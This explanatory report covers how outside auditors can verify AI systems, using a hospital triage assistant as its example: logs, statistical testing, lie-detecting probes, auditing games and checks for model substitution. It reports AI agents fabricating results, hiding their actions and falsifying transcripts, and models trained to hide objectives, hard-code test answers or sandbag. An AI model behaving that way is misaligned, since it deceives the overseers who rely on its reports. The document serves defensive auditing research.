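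A mismatch between two records doesn't establish what happened. Zhao and colleagues construct an example in which an AI agent's signed log shows three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged route, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. In the same example, a company has lost an hour of the log that would show whether a person had approved another email. Zhao and colleagues would have the auditor report that question as undecidable and the lost log as a separate failing, instead of treating the missing record as proof of a violation.

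An auditor can disprove the claim that the log holds every suggestion by confirming one that is missing, but supporting the claim requires an independent record that would have shown any omission. The hospital has such a record only for its own patients. If the vendor's published figures cover 40 hospitals, the auditor needs records from the others too, or has to limit the conclusion to this hospital.

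### Facebook's missing users

In September 2021, Facebook disclosed that data it had given to misinformation researchers left out roughly half of its US users. The data, shared through a consortium called Social Science One, showed how people interacted with links on the site, and academics had been using it for about two years. According to The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021), the data covered only people who had engaged with political pages enough to reveal their leanings.

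Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found the problem by comparing the researchers' data with figures that Facebook had released that August about its top posts, according to ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data*. Facebook blamed a technical error. A hash chain over the dataset would not have revealed the problem, because the data was already flawed when Facebook put it in. Both sets of figures came from Facebook, so Giglietto's comparison could have missed an error that affected both.

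The half of users missing from the data was not a random sample. In an addendum to *Examining Potential Bias in Large-Scale Censored Data*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) reran their analysis on the corrected data and found that the share of clicks going to fake news fell from 10% to 7%. The mistake had made Facebook look worse than it was, which is evidence against a deliberate omission. The corrected share was still nearly three times the 2.5% in a representative sample from the audience-measurement company Nielsen, mainly because the Facebook dataset excluded links with fewer than 100 public shares. The researchers already knew about that exclusion, and it distorted the figure more than the undisclosed omission of users did.

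### Records that AI agents and their software write

An AI agent takes actions as well as answering questions. A program called a harness passes messages between the model and its tools, and usually writes the only record of what happened. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

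They then made one harness falsify its own record. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The record's hash chain still verified in all 28 runs, because the record was false before the harness hashed it. Even without interference, SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, dropped some of the model's tool calls from its records in 19 of 28 runs in one set of tests.

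The researchers' remedy was to keep a second record outside the harness's control. It held every message to and from the model, every program started and every file changed. They then checked each record against the other. In a test with the comparison rules fixed in advance, this caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. An earlier test caught 109 of 115 alterations, but the rules fixed beforehand also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. The researchers reduced that to one by adding exemptions after seeing the records. The method therefore seems to work well once someone has learned the quirks of each record format.

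The company that supplied the model had kept its own copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched the ledger exactly. If a triage vendor rents its model, the supplier's copies could also confirm what the model produced, provided the auditor can get them. They wouldn't show what the vendor's filter did to the answer afterwards.

Two records can also match and both be false. Dai and colleagues had a harness change a software test's result from fail to pass before the model saw it. The harness's record and the ledger of messages both contained the false result. Only the part of the ledger that tracked programs showed the failure, because it had stored the test's failure code. It did so in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. In the hospital, the vendor's software might garble a blood pressure before sending it to the model. The model supplier's copy would contain the same wrong number,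 so the auditor would have to check the hospital's patient record.

Agents may have their own reasons to falsify records. In a May 2026 report, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. Some fabricated results or tried to hide what they had done, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Agents in OpenAI's July 2026 incident also falsified parts of their transcripts. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, from October 2026, METR argued that companies should protect the tools that observe AI systems as security-critical infrastructure. In practice, an agent should not be able to write to the log or access the keys used to sign it.

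### How many records to check

To find records that were false when written, or that someone altered before lodging the root, an auditor can check a random sample against another source. If *f* is the share of entries that are wrong, the formula for an error-free sample gives a chance of (1 − *f*)ⁿ that all *n* chosen entries are sound. The chance of finding at least one wrong entry is therefore

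1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1% of entries are wrong, 300 checks give 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

The formula assumes that the auditor chooses the entries, and only after the vendor has submitted the root. Otherwise the vendor could correct the chosen entries before handing them over.

The calculation also assumes that checking a wrong entry always exposes it, which requires an independent and accurate source of truth. If a fraction *f* of entries are wrong and the source reveals only a fraction *d* of those, the chance of finding at least one in *n* checks falls to 1 − (1 − *df*)ⁿ. When *d* is one half and 1% of entries are wrong, 300 checks have about a 78% chance of finding one, and the auditor needs about 600 to get back to 95%. If the vendor's "source documents" come from the same faulty database as the log, *d* may be zero, in which case the checks will not find any wrong entries.

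Careful reading is a poor substitute for such a source. Dai and colleagues asked AI models and people to spot records with a single careful alteration. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the unaltered ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the unaltered ones. Human readers, judging by majority vote of three, flagged 37% and 10%. At the first model's rates, a sample of 300 entries with 3 wrong ones would produce about 16 flags, of which only one or two would be correct, and the auditor would still need another source to tell which.

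Random checks are also likely to miss a few targeted changes. If the vendor altered 5 entries out of 100,000, all for patients who later died, 300 random checks would have only a 1.5% chance of including any of them. An auditor who suspects this should get a list of deaths and unexpected returns from the hospital and check all the corresponding log entries as well.

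## Testing the running system directly

Logs cover only what has already happened, and the vendor writes them. An auditor can also test the assistant by choosing some patients, sending their details, grading the suggestions and estimating an error rate from the grades. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* counts the ability to look ahead as an advantage of such tests. If no child with a snake bite has come to the hospital this year, the log has no such case, but the auditor can invent one. The test covers the filter and the connected tools as well as the model, as long as the vendor gives the auditor the same product that the nurses use.

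### Choosing patients and grading the answers

To estimate how often the assistant fails with the hospital's patients, the auditor should pick past patients at random from the hospital's records, because the hospital already knows what was wrong with most of them. An auditor looking for faults will instead choose specific kinds of cases, such as elderly patients with chest pain or records with no blood pressure reading, and should report those results separately.

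Suppose the assistant underrates 4% of elderly patients with chest pain and 0.2% of everyone else. If the auditor draws half the test from each group, the measured error rate is 2.1%, about four times the vendor's promised limit of 1 in 200. But if elderly patients with chest pain make up only 5% of arrivals, the rate in the hospital is 0.39%. The vendor has then kept its promise, though the hospital would still want to know that the rate for elderly patients with chest pain is 4%.

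Clinicians can grade the suggestions by deciding how urgent each case was before they see what the assistant said. For an AI agent, the reply alone may not be enough to grade, because an agent might tell a nurse that it has checked the patient's allergies without opening the record. *PROBE* (2026), a method for testing whether agents follow policies, lets its AI auditor see only what a customer would see, so an ordinary user could run into any violation it finds. It then grades each conversation against the full record, including the agent's tool calls. An outside auditor could do the same if the operator handed over the records of the test conversations, which is a much smaller request than access to the model.

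Clinicians' time is expensive, so an auditor may want to use another AI model for grading. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against computing statistics directly from an AI judge's scores, even when the judge agrees well with people. The scores may be slightly biased in one direction, and grading more answers makes the result look more precise without making it more accurate. For many numerical scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was almost perfect.

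Arawjo recommends a correction called prediction-powered inference, in which people grade a random subset and the auditor uses the disagreements to adjust the judge's total. Suppose the judge marks 60 of 3,000 suggestions as errors, or 2%. Clinicians grade 500 of the same suggestions and find 6 errors where the judge found 10. The judge's rate was 0.8 percentage points too high on that subset, so the corrected rate is 1.2%. The margin of error has to account for how few disagreements this adjustment is based on. Arawjo's software does not compute anything with fewer than 15 human grades, and an auditor looking for rare errors would need far more.

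### Turning a count of errors into a range

If the auditor finds errors in a share *p̂* of *n* randomly chosen cases, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate is

*p̂* ± 1.96 × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*) ÷ *n*)

A 95% confidence interval is calculated so that, if many auditors repeated the test with fresh samples, about 95% of their intervals should contain the true rate. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which a model identifies 264 of 300 cases, or 88%, and the interval is 84.3% to 91.7%.

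The formula works badly for rare errors. If the assistant makes 3 errors in 600 cases, the interval runs from −0.06% to 1.06%, although a rate can't be negative. If it makes none, the interval runs from 0% to 0%, wrongly implying that the assistant is perfect. The formula is also unreliable for small samples, even when the intervals look sensible. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*) ran simulations in which intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time when based on 100 questions.

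Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a 1927 formula that works better for rates near 0 or 1. For 264 out of 300, the Wilson interval is 83.8% to 91.2%, so the choice of interval hardly matters. For 3 errors in 600, it is 0.17% to 1.46%, so the true rate could plausibly be a third of the observed 0.5% or nearly three times as high.

When a test finds no errors, the auditor can use the rule of three to estimate how high the error rate could still be. After *n* cases, the upper limit is about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, or 1% for 300 cases and 0.1% for 3,000. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The 600 error-free cases for the vendor's promise came from the same calculation, solved for the number of cases instead of the error rate.

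Requiring 600 cases without an error would be hard on a good vendor. If the assistant's true error rate is 0.25%, half the promised limit, it has only a 22% chance of passing. A larger test that tolerates some errors is fairer. If the auditor sends 3,000 cases and accepts up to 8 errors, an assistant exactly at the 0.5% limit would pass about 4% of the time, and one at 0.25% about 66%. The auditor should fix the number of cases and the pass mark beforehand, because these percentages no longer hold if the auditor keeps testing until the result looks good or bad.

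All of these calculations treat the cases as independent. An auditor might write 50 cases and make 12 versions of each by changing the patient's age or the wording. If the assistant always gets either all 12 versions of a case right or all 12 wrong, the 600 tests contain no more information than 50, and the rule of three gives a limit of 6%, not 0.5%. Real results would fall somewhere in between. Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard adjustment for grouped questions also gave unreliable intervals when there were few questions, and they preferred a Bayesian model that accounts for the groups. Sending the same case several times is still useful because the assistant's answers may vary, but the repeats don't count as independent cases.

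### What more access, more queries and more computing power buy

Some properties of a model are harder to determine through queries than its error rate. Goyal and colleagues simulated auditors with small neural networks, which they called probes. They gave them three tasks and varied the probes' access, number of queries and computing power. At the lowest level of access, a probe saw only the audited model's answer. Higher levels added the model's numerical confidence, and then its hidden layers (the intermediate calculations between input and output), starting with the layer nearest the output. The researchers measured computing power by the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) in the probe, and ran every combination 64 times.

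For the second and third tasks, they scored the probe by AUROC, the measure Epic used for its sepsis model, with dishonest answers in place of patients with sepsis. With 10 lies and 10 honest answers, there are 100 ways to pair a lie with an honest answer. If the probe gives the lie the higher suspicion score in 90 of those pairs, the AUROC is 0.90. The share of answers the probe flags that are actually lies can differ from 90%, because it also depends on the threshold for flagging and on how common lies are.

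| Task | Models audited | Effect of more queries | Effect of deeper access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Detect swapped answers | 1,500 small classifiers | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | AUROC rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average |
| Detect lies | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | AUROC rises by about 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them | First hidden layer adds 0.13, and each later one 0.01 or less |

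A fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If the assistant rates 30% of men and 22% of women as urgent, the gap is 0.08. The probe received between 4 and 100 queries with the model's answers and had to estimate the gap. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Making the probe larger reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

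This makes sense because the gap is a property of the answers, and hidden layers add little to what the answers already contain. An auditor could also measure the gap without a neural network, by subtracting one group's average from the other's. With 50 men and 50 women, the gap of 8 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 17 points, so the auditor couldn't tell whether there was a gap. With 2,500 of each, the margin would be about 2.4 points. The benefit of computing power in the study comes partly from the probe's design. The number of inputs to the probe grew with the number of queries, and some of the smallest probes had layers only one or two neurons wide.

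**Swapped answers.** In the second task, a dishonest developer answered the auditor's query with the model's response to a different one. This would be like an auditor submitting the case of a 70-year-old with chest pain and the vendor returning the assistant's genuine answer for someone else. To avoid suspicion, the developer chose an input similar to the auditor's that produced the opposite prediction with about the same confidence.

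With access to predictions alone, the probe's AUROC stayed at about 0.50, no better than guessing, regardless of how many queries or parameters it had. A prediction such as "urgent" doesn't show which patient it belongs to. Access to the model's confidence raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05, bringing it to 0.69. These averages include very weak auditors, some with a single query per model, so a well-equipped auditor would do better.

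The swap was harder to detect when the developer cheated more carefully. In an earlier version, the developer didn't match the confidence of the two answers, and a probe that saw the confidence could detect the swap almost perfectly. The simulated developer could also have cheated more carefully than it did, since it passed on the real hidden layers for the wrong input without trying to fake them. Goyal and colleagues think that faking many layers consistently would be difficult, but they didn't test this.

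**Lies.** The third task used four openly available language models from the Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. A user asked whether a statement was true, and the model had hidden instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive. An answer counted as a lie if it was wrong under instructions to deceive but the model answered correctly otherwise. The probe received the question and the answer but not the instructions.

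With 100 example conversations and access to one hidden layer, the probe's AUROC was 0.92. With 3,000 conversations and no access to hidden layers, it was 0.90 when the probe received the text and the probability the model had assigned to each word, and 0.86 when it received only the text. The best result, 0.98, came from 3,000 conversations and access to one hidden layer. A larger probe made little difference, and logistic regression, one of the simplest statistical methods, did about as well as the neural networks.

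This comparison seems to favor access over data, though more varied data might have closed the gap. The 3,000 conversations came from only about 300 to 330 statements per model, so the later examples mostly repeated earlier material. The balance also differed between models. For Mistral, 3,000 conversations without hidden layers scored 0.88, while 100 conversations with one hidden layer scored 0.85.

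The probes did much worse on kinds of lies that weren't in their training data. With the most data and the deepest access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new kind of lie, the model denied knowing the answer to a question from a user who had announced harmful intentions. In another, the model picked a wrong answer to such a question, and the probes detected these lies no better than chance for Llama (0.49) and Mistral (0.47). For probes with access to hidden layers, training on more examples of the original kind of lie slightly lowered the average score on the new kinds. An auditor's lie detector could therefore perform almost perfectly in tests and still miss the lies that matter, because a deployed model is unlikely to lie in the same way as in the auditor's training examples.

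### The case against relying on queries

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the average error rate across patients like those in the sample, but it doesn't rule out a serious fault that only a rare input triggers. If the assistant fails whenever a certain drug appears in the notes, and 1 patient in 50,000 takes that drug, a random sample of 600 patients has about a 1% chance of including anyone who takes it. Casper and colleagues point out that queries can prove that a failure exists, but no finite number of them can prove that none does without further assumptions.

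An auditor who has the model's weights can search for failures in better ways. The auditor can calculate how a small change to each part of the input would affect the output, and use the results to search for an input that makes the model fail. The auditor can also briefly retrain the model to see whether it still has a harmful ability that its developer tried to remove. Casper and colleagues concede that some query-only attacks on language models work as well as those that use the weights, but the two methods tend to find different failures. People and query-based searches usually find inputs in ordinary language that cause failures, while searches that use the weights often find strings of apparent gibberish that nobody would think to try.

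Inside access might also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to users' political views. Queries can only add examples of conversations in which the model did or didn't pander. Casper and colleagues suggest checking whether a classifier could tell from the model's internal state that a user had revealed conservative or liberal views. If it couldn't, the model would have nothing to base the pandering on. But the classifier might also fail because it is a poor one, and Casper and colleagues describe the methods for reading a model's internal state as imperfect.

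Goyal and colleagues' second task supports this case, since an auditor with only the predictions could not succeed at it. Their first task doesn't contradict it, because an average can be accurate even if the system has a rare fault. Casper and colleagues also warn that a model may pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still reason in a biased way. The fairness-gap task wasn't designed to detect this.

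### Auditing games

Researchers can compare kinds of access more directly with an auditing game, in which they train a model to have a hidden flaw and see whether auditors who don't know the flaw can find it. In a 2025 game organised by Samuel Marks and others, the model's hidden objective was to exploit errors in the system that scored it. Three of four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Goyal and colleagues add that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only send queries did not.

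This result is consistent with the case for deeper access, but it can't establish how much the weights themselves matter, because there were only four teams and training data is outside-the-box access, not white-box. Searching the data could reveal a planted objective without any study of the model's internal calculations.

A human team can't repeat the same auditing game, so researchers have started using AI agents as auditors. One of the agents in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* held hundreds of conversations in parallel and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour between them, such as flattering users or secretly favouring one country's interests, and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation succeeded if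 any of the agent's 10 final guesses was right.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations. The best tool, which didn't require access to the model's internals, raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. White-box tools did less well. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but on models with stronger training against confession they lowered it by almost 4 percentage points. One of them, designed to push the model towards honesty, cut the overall rate to 22.3% because models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

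The tools sometimes found useful evidence that the agent failed to use. One model cheated at programming tasks by writing the expected test answers into its code, and a white-box tool identified features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming. The agent responded with general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. It ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that is no longer current, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect better agents to need less help. This agent gained little from inside access, but a more capable auditor might gain more.

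The successful tools also need considerably more access than a customer has, though it is still black-box access. Neither a nurse nor the hospital's software can make the triage assistant drop its role and continue raw text, because the vendor's application adds its own instructions to every request. An auditor would have to ask the vendor, and perhaps the company that supplies its model, for a direct connection to the model.

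Deeper access also didn't reliably help in two other experiments. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in clinical models and gave an AI auditor three white-box tools in addition to ordinary queries. All three tools helped it find racial bias, but one made age bias harder to find. Ordinary queries worked best on the models that put their bias into words most often. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), human auditors looked for models that deliberately underperformed in tests. The auditors received more access as the game went on but still misclassified most of the models. The game had only one team of auditors and a few models, too few to establish how often such auditing would fail.

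### From small classifiers to hosted products

The classifiers in Goyal and colleagues' first two tasks each took five numbers as input and had only 865 parameters, while the language models in their third task had up to 72 billion. The reasons behind two of the results don't depend on model size: more queries improve an estimate of an average, and an auditor who sees only the answer can't detect a well-chosen false one. It is unknown how much the hidden layers of a large commercial model would reveal about swapped answers.

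The simulated auditors also had training material that a real one would lack. The researchers trained the probe to estimate fairness gaps using 1,155 models whose true gaps they knew, and to detect swapped answers using about 1,050 models with examples of both honest and dishonest responses. The hospital's auditor has one assistant to examine and no labelled examples of the vendor cheating. The auditor could train a probe on open models instead, but the fall from 0.99 to 0.67 happened even when the audited model stayed the same and only the type of lie changed. However, Goyal and colleagues treat their scores as a minimum for what an auditor could achieve with the same resources, because someone may invent a better probe.

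The language models in the lie-detection task are closer in scale to a commercial product, but the researchers studied them without the filters, patient records and other software around a hosted assistant. Brundage and colleagues warn against treating a test of one component as a test of the whole system. If the assistant underrates a patient because it received last year's medication list, the model's hidden layers may show nothing wrong, since the model correctly handled the information it was given. A test through the hospital's own connection could expose that error if the test patient has a record for the assistant to look up.

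## Checking that the tested model is the one users get

A test of the running assistant is useful only if the auditor's cases go to the same model the nurses use for their patients. Model substitution, which means serving a different model from the one claimed or tested, can make a sound test irrelevant.

Suppose the vendor's main model underrates 0.25% of patients. When traffic is heavy, the vendor's software sends some requests to a cheaper model that underrates 2%, and this happens to 30% of the hospital's requests. An auditor who runs 3,000 cases overnight, when traffic is light, reaches only the main model and will probably pass the assistant. The hospital's patients face an error rate of 0.7 × 0.25% + 0.3 × 2%, or about 0.78%, so the vendor has broken its promise of fewer than 1 in 200 (0.5%). The auditor's confidence interval is correct for the main model but doesn't apply to the requests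 sent to the cheaper one.

### Why operators substitute models

Some substitutions are dishonest, but many have ordinary causes. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) give the examples of a provider that uses a smaller model to raise its profit margin and one that reroutes requests because the advertised model is overloaded. Providers also commonly save money through quantization, which stores each model weight in fewer bits, such as 8 or 4 instead of 16. The compressed model needs less memory and usually gives similar answers. An operator may also install a new version without telling its clients.

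Substitution can be accidental. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites a bug report about LM Studio, a program for running models, whose server ignored the model name in a request if only one model was running.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists other ways to save money, including shortening the input, using cheaper hidden instructions, cutting the reasoning before each answer and reusing an answer to a similar request. A contract that names only the model might permit all of these, but any could change what the nurse sees.

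### Comparing samples of output

An outside auditor can check whether the provider has swapped in a different model by sending the same prompts to the service and to a trusted reference copy. The replies won't match exactly, because language models usually generate text partly at random, so the auditor has to test whether both sets of replies could have come from the same model.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares a service's replies with those of a reference copy of the model by counting the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token. Suppose two replies from the reference copy match at 20 of 50 positions on average, and so do two replies from the service. If a reply from each also matches at 20, the distance between the samples is 20 + 20 − 2 × 20 = 0. If they match at only 16, the distance is 8. Statisticians call this kind of distance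 the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. To check whether chance could explain the distance, the auditor can shuffle all the replies into two random piles, measure the distance between the piles, and repeat this 1,000 times. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the auditor concludes that the service differs from the reference.

With 25 prompts and an average of 10 replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked models, so it detected a typical change about three times in four. The researchers then tested 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 per audit, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. But its replies also seemed less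 varied than Meta's, which a change of settings could cause, so the result doesn't prove that Perplexity had swapped the model. Together AI's services passed every test. The paper discloses that Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, and that the company did not see the results before publication.

Cai and colleagues got weaker results from the same test. On smaller models, it detected compression less than 20% of the time. It did better on larger models, but when only 20% of the replies came from the compressed version, it raised the alarm about 5% of the time, which is also how often it would do so for an honest service. Other methods had trouble with compression too:

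- Classifiers trained to recognise a model's style were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing.
- Models asked to identify themselves gave a family name at best, and a hidden instruction could often change it.
- Benchmark scores hardly moved. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a test of general knowledge, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%.

Zhu and colleagues designed a test that uses ordinary user prompts and sends each to the service only once, so that the queries don't stand out. The auditor collects 100 replies to each prompt from the reference copy, then scores these and the service's reply by how unlikely their words are under that copy. If the service's reply scores higher than 37 of the 100, its rank is 0.37. Over 100 prompts, the ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the models are the same, and bunch together if they differ.

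In the experiments, the share of replies from a compressed model ranged from 0% to 100%. Each figure below is the detection rate averaged over that range, so a figure near 1 would mean the test almost always detected substitution, even when few replies were substituted.

| Model | 4-bit, rank test | 4-bit, MMD test | 8-bit, rank test | 8-bit, MMD test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
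| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The rank test detected 4-bit models better than the MMD test did, but neither reliably detected the 8-bit versions. Both were much better at detecting models given a hidden instruction to ignore their safety training. Minor formatting differences can also cause false alarms. Hugging Face's service left out the space at the start of each Mistral reply, and the MMD test flagged the service every time. After the researchers restored the space, the flag rate fell to 21%. They haven't tested their own method against an operator who knows how it works.

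More recent tests are designed to distinguish substitution from legitimate differences in settings. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest providers choose their own temperature (which controls how random the replies are), default instructions and software, usually without documenting them. An auditor who compares a service with one reference copy may therefore mistake these choices for a different model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes an 80-query test that flagged 78% of swaps to a different model and only 8% of slight temperature changes. It also flagged 61% of large changes in how much the model reasoned before answering. The paper counts these flags as false alarms, but a hospital paying for careful reasoning would want to know about such changes.

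Passing the MMD test is weaker evidence than failing it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the test on unofficial services that offered well-known models, and found that one service's GPT-5 gave different outputs from OpenAI's. It warns that a pass does not certify that a service provides the model it claims to, because the test covers only the samples collected.

### When there is no reference copy

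Most of these tests need a copy of the model, which the hospital's auditor won't have. Gao and colleagues suggest using the service's earlier replies as the reference instead. The auditor could save the assistant's answers during the main test, send the same cases through the hospital's connection every month, and compare the new answers with the saved ones. A change would suggest that the test results may be out of date, although this method can't identify the original model. Brundage and colleagues also call for automated monitoring of a service's behaviour and configuration between full audits.

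A triage assistant's answers also contain much less information than paragraphs of text. Suppose the assistant returns one of five urgency levels, and repeating a case changes the answer 1% of the time with the same model and 2% of the time with a substitute. In 500 cases, the auditor would expect 5 changes from the original model and 10 from the substitute, a difference that chance could easily hide. With 3,000 cases, the expected numbers are 30 and 60, which are much easier to tell apart. If the assistant also writes a short explanation, the auditor should compare that too.

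### Hashes and routing rules

An auditor on the operator's site can check directly whether the model in service is the one that was tested. During the main test, an engineer computes a hash of the weights, and the auditor keeps it. Later, the auditor watches an engineer compute the hash of the weights then in service and compares the two. Changing any weight changes the hash, so this check would catch the 8-bit compression that the statistical tests missed. It would also flag a harmless conversion to another file format, which the operator would have to explain.

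A matching hash shows only that a file is the right one. The vendor might keep the approved weights on disk while its servers run something else, so the auditor should start from a running server and trace which file it loaded. The auditor also needs to check enough servers. If 10 of the vendor's 200 servers run a cheaper model, a random check of 20 has about a 1 in 3 chance of missing all of them. A script could hash the weights on all 200, but the auditor would have to inspect the script.

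The routing configuration decides which model receives each request. It might send requests to a smaller model when the queue is long, try a new version on 5% of traffic, or treat one customer differently. The auditor should read the configuration's history as well as its current version, since a rule that applied only in March could have affected patients that month. If the vendor rents its model from a supplier and the configuration requests the "latest" version, neither the configuration nor the vendor's own hashes will show which version the supplier served.

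### Replaying logged requests

Replay means running a logged input again and comparing the new output with the recorded one. Unlike an inspection of today's servers, it can provide evidence about which model answered last month's requests. The log must contain everything the model received, including the hidden instructions, any records it looked up and the settings. A dishonest vendor could rerun old requests on the approved model and rewrite its log, so the auditor should compare the replayed answers with the ones the hospital saved.

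Even an honest replay may not match exactly, because computers round most of the numbers in a model's calculations, and the order of calculation can change the result. With four significant digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 1,000 + 0.8, which rounds to 1,001. Solberg (2026) explains in *Sable* that the order can vary with the software and with the batch of requests that a server processes together. If two words are almost tied, rounding can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply may then differ. Cai and colleagues compared several hosted services with local copies, using a setting that always picks the most likely word. Over 100 queries, the outputs never matched exactly.

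The auditor can avoid much of this divergence by feeding the recorded reply back into the model and checking whether each word was a plausible choice, given the recorded words before it. If the model narrowly prefers a different word at one point, the rest of the comparison is unaffected. *TOPLOC* compares the model's intermediate calculations instead. According to Song, the operator stores 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, and the checker recomputes the values in one pass, allowing for small numerical differences. In its own tests, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms, even across different hardware. Song also describes DiFR, a 2025 method that can synchronise the random choices in the original run and the replay, or compare internal calculations. DiFR distinguished 4-bit models from the originals almost perfectly.

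To set a tolerance, the auditor can run the approved model on different machines and at different batch sizes to see how much its outputs vary. The auditor should then run a likely substitute, such as the 8-bit version, and confirm that its outputs fall outside that range. If the two ranges overlap, any threshold will reject some outputs from the approved model or accept some from the substitute.

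A tolerance also leaves room for an operator to save money by skipping some computation, which the client might not notice. Song measured how much computation an operator could skip in one small model without changing the outputs by more than rounding error, if it knew exactly which parts of a long input to ignore. For inputs of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, the operator could skip 34% to 55%.

Replay methods need the model's weights and the full input, and some also need the random seed. Song regards this as a fatal problem for customers of a closed model, who have none of these. An auditor on the operator's premises could still use the methods without taking the weights away.

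### Attestation by trusted hardware

Some processors can run software in a secure enclave, an isolated and encrypted part of the computer that its owner can't read or alter. The chip hashes the software it loads and signs the hash with a key that nobody is supposed to be able to extract. An outsider can check this signed hash, called an attestation, to find out what the enclave is running.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses enclaves to connect an audit to later use of the model. The vendor loads its encrypted weights and the auditor loads the test, and neither has to show its material to the other. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed statement that links the hashes of the weights, test code and test data to the result. When the vendor later deploys the model, another enclave checks the hash of the weights and does not run if the hash has changed.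 Each reply comes with its own attestation, which the hospital's software can verify.

The prototype ran a small Llama model, compressed to 4 bits, on ordinary processors. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on similar processors without an enclave and $0.12 on a graphics processor (GPU). Using ordinary processors instead of a GPU multiplied the cost by about 22, and the enclave then roughly doubled it. Cai and colleagues tested a GPU with built-in enclave support, which lost 15% of its speed when handling one request at a time and 3% when handling 64. With slowdowns this small, the main obstacle is getting operators to offer attestation.

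The hospital still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, its signing keys and its firmware. Schnabl and colleagues note that researchers have found ways to attack enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues' design lets clients reject software with a known weakness. The hospital also has to know which hash to expect. Google's Private AI Compute service gives a server its credentials only if the server's attestation matches Google's internal reference values, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. An outside auditor couldn't rely on that check without knowing what those values represent.

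### Cryptographic proof of inference

A client can use a cryptographic proof to check, without trusting the operator or a chip manufacturer, that a particular model produced a particular reply. In November 2026 Anthropic published FlashProve, a prototype it developed with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare.

The operator publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which fixes them without revealing them. For each reply, it encodes a record of the calculation so that a false step affects much of the encoded record, then commits to that record with a Merkle tree. The checker examines a few positions that the operator could not choose in advance. A false calculation has a negligible chance of passing.

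Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives figures for FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. One GPU processed about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens was about 19 megabytes, and checking it took 21 seconds on a single processor thread. Preparation for each model took 39 minutes and covered about 16 million requests. Generating the proofs took 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. This was still a large improvement on VerInf, an earlier system that took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

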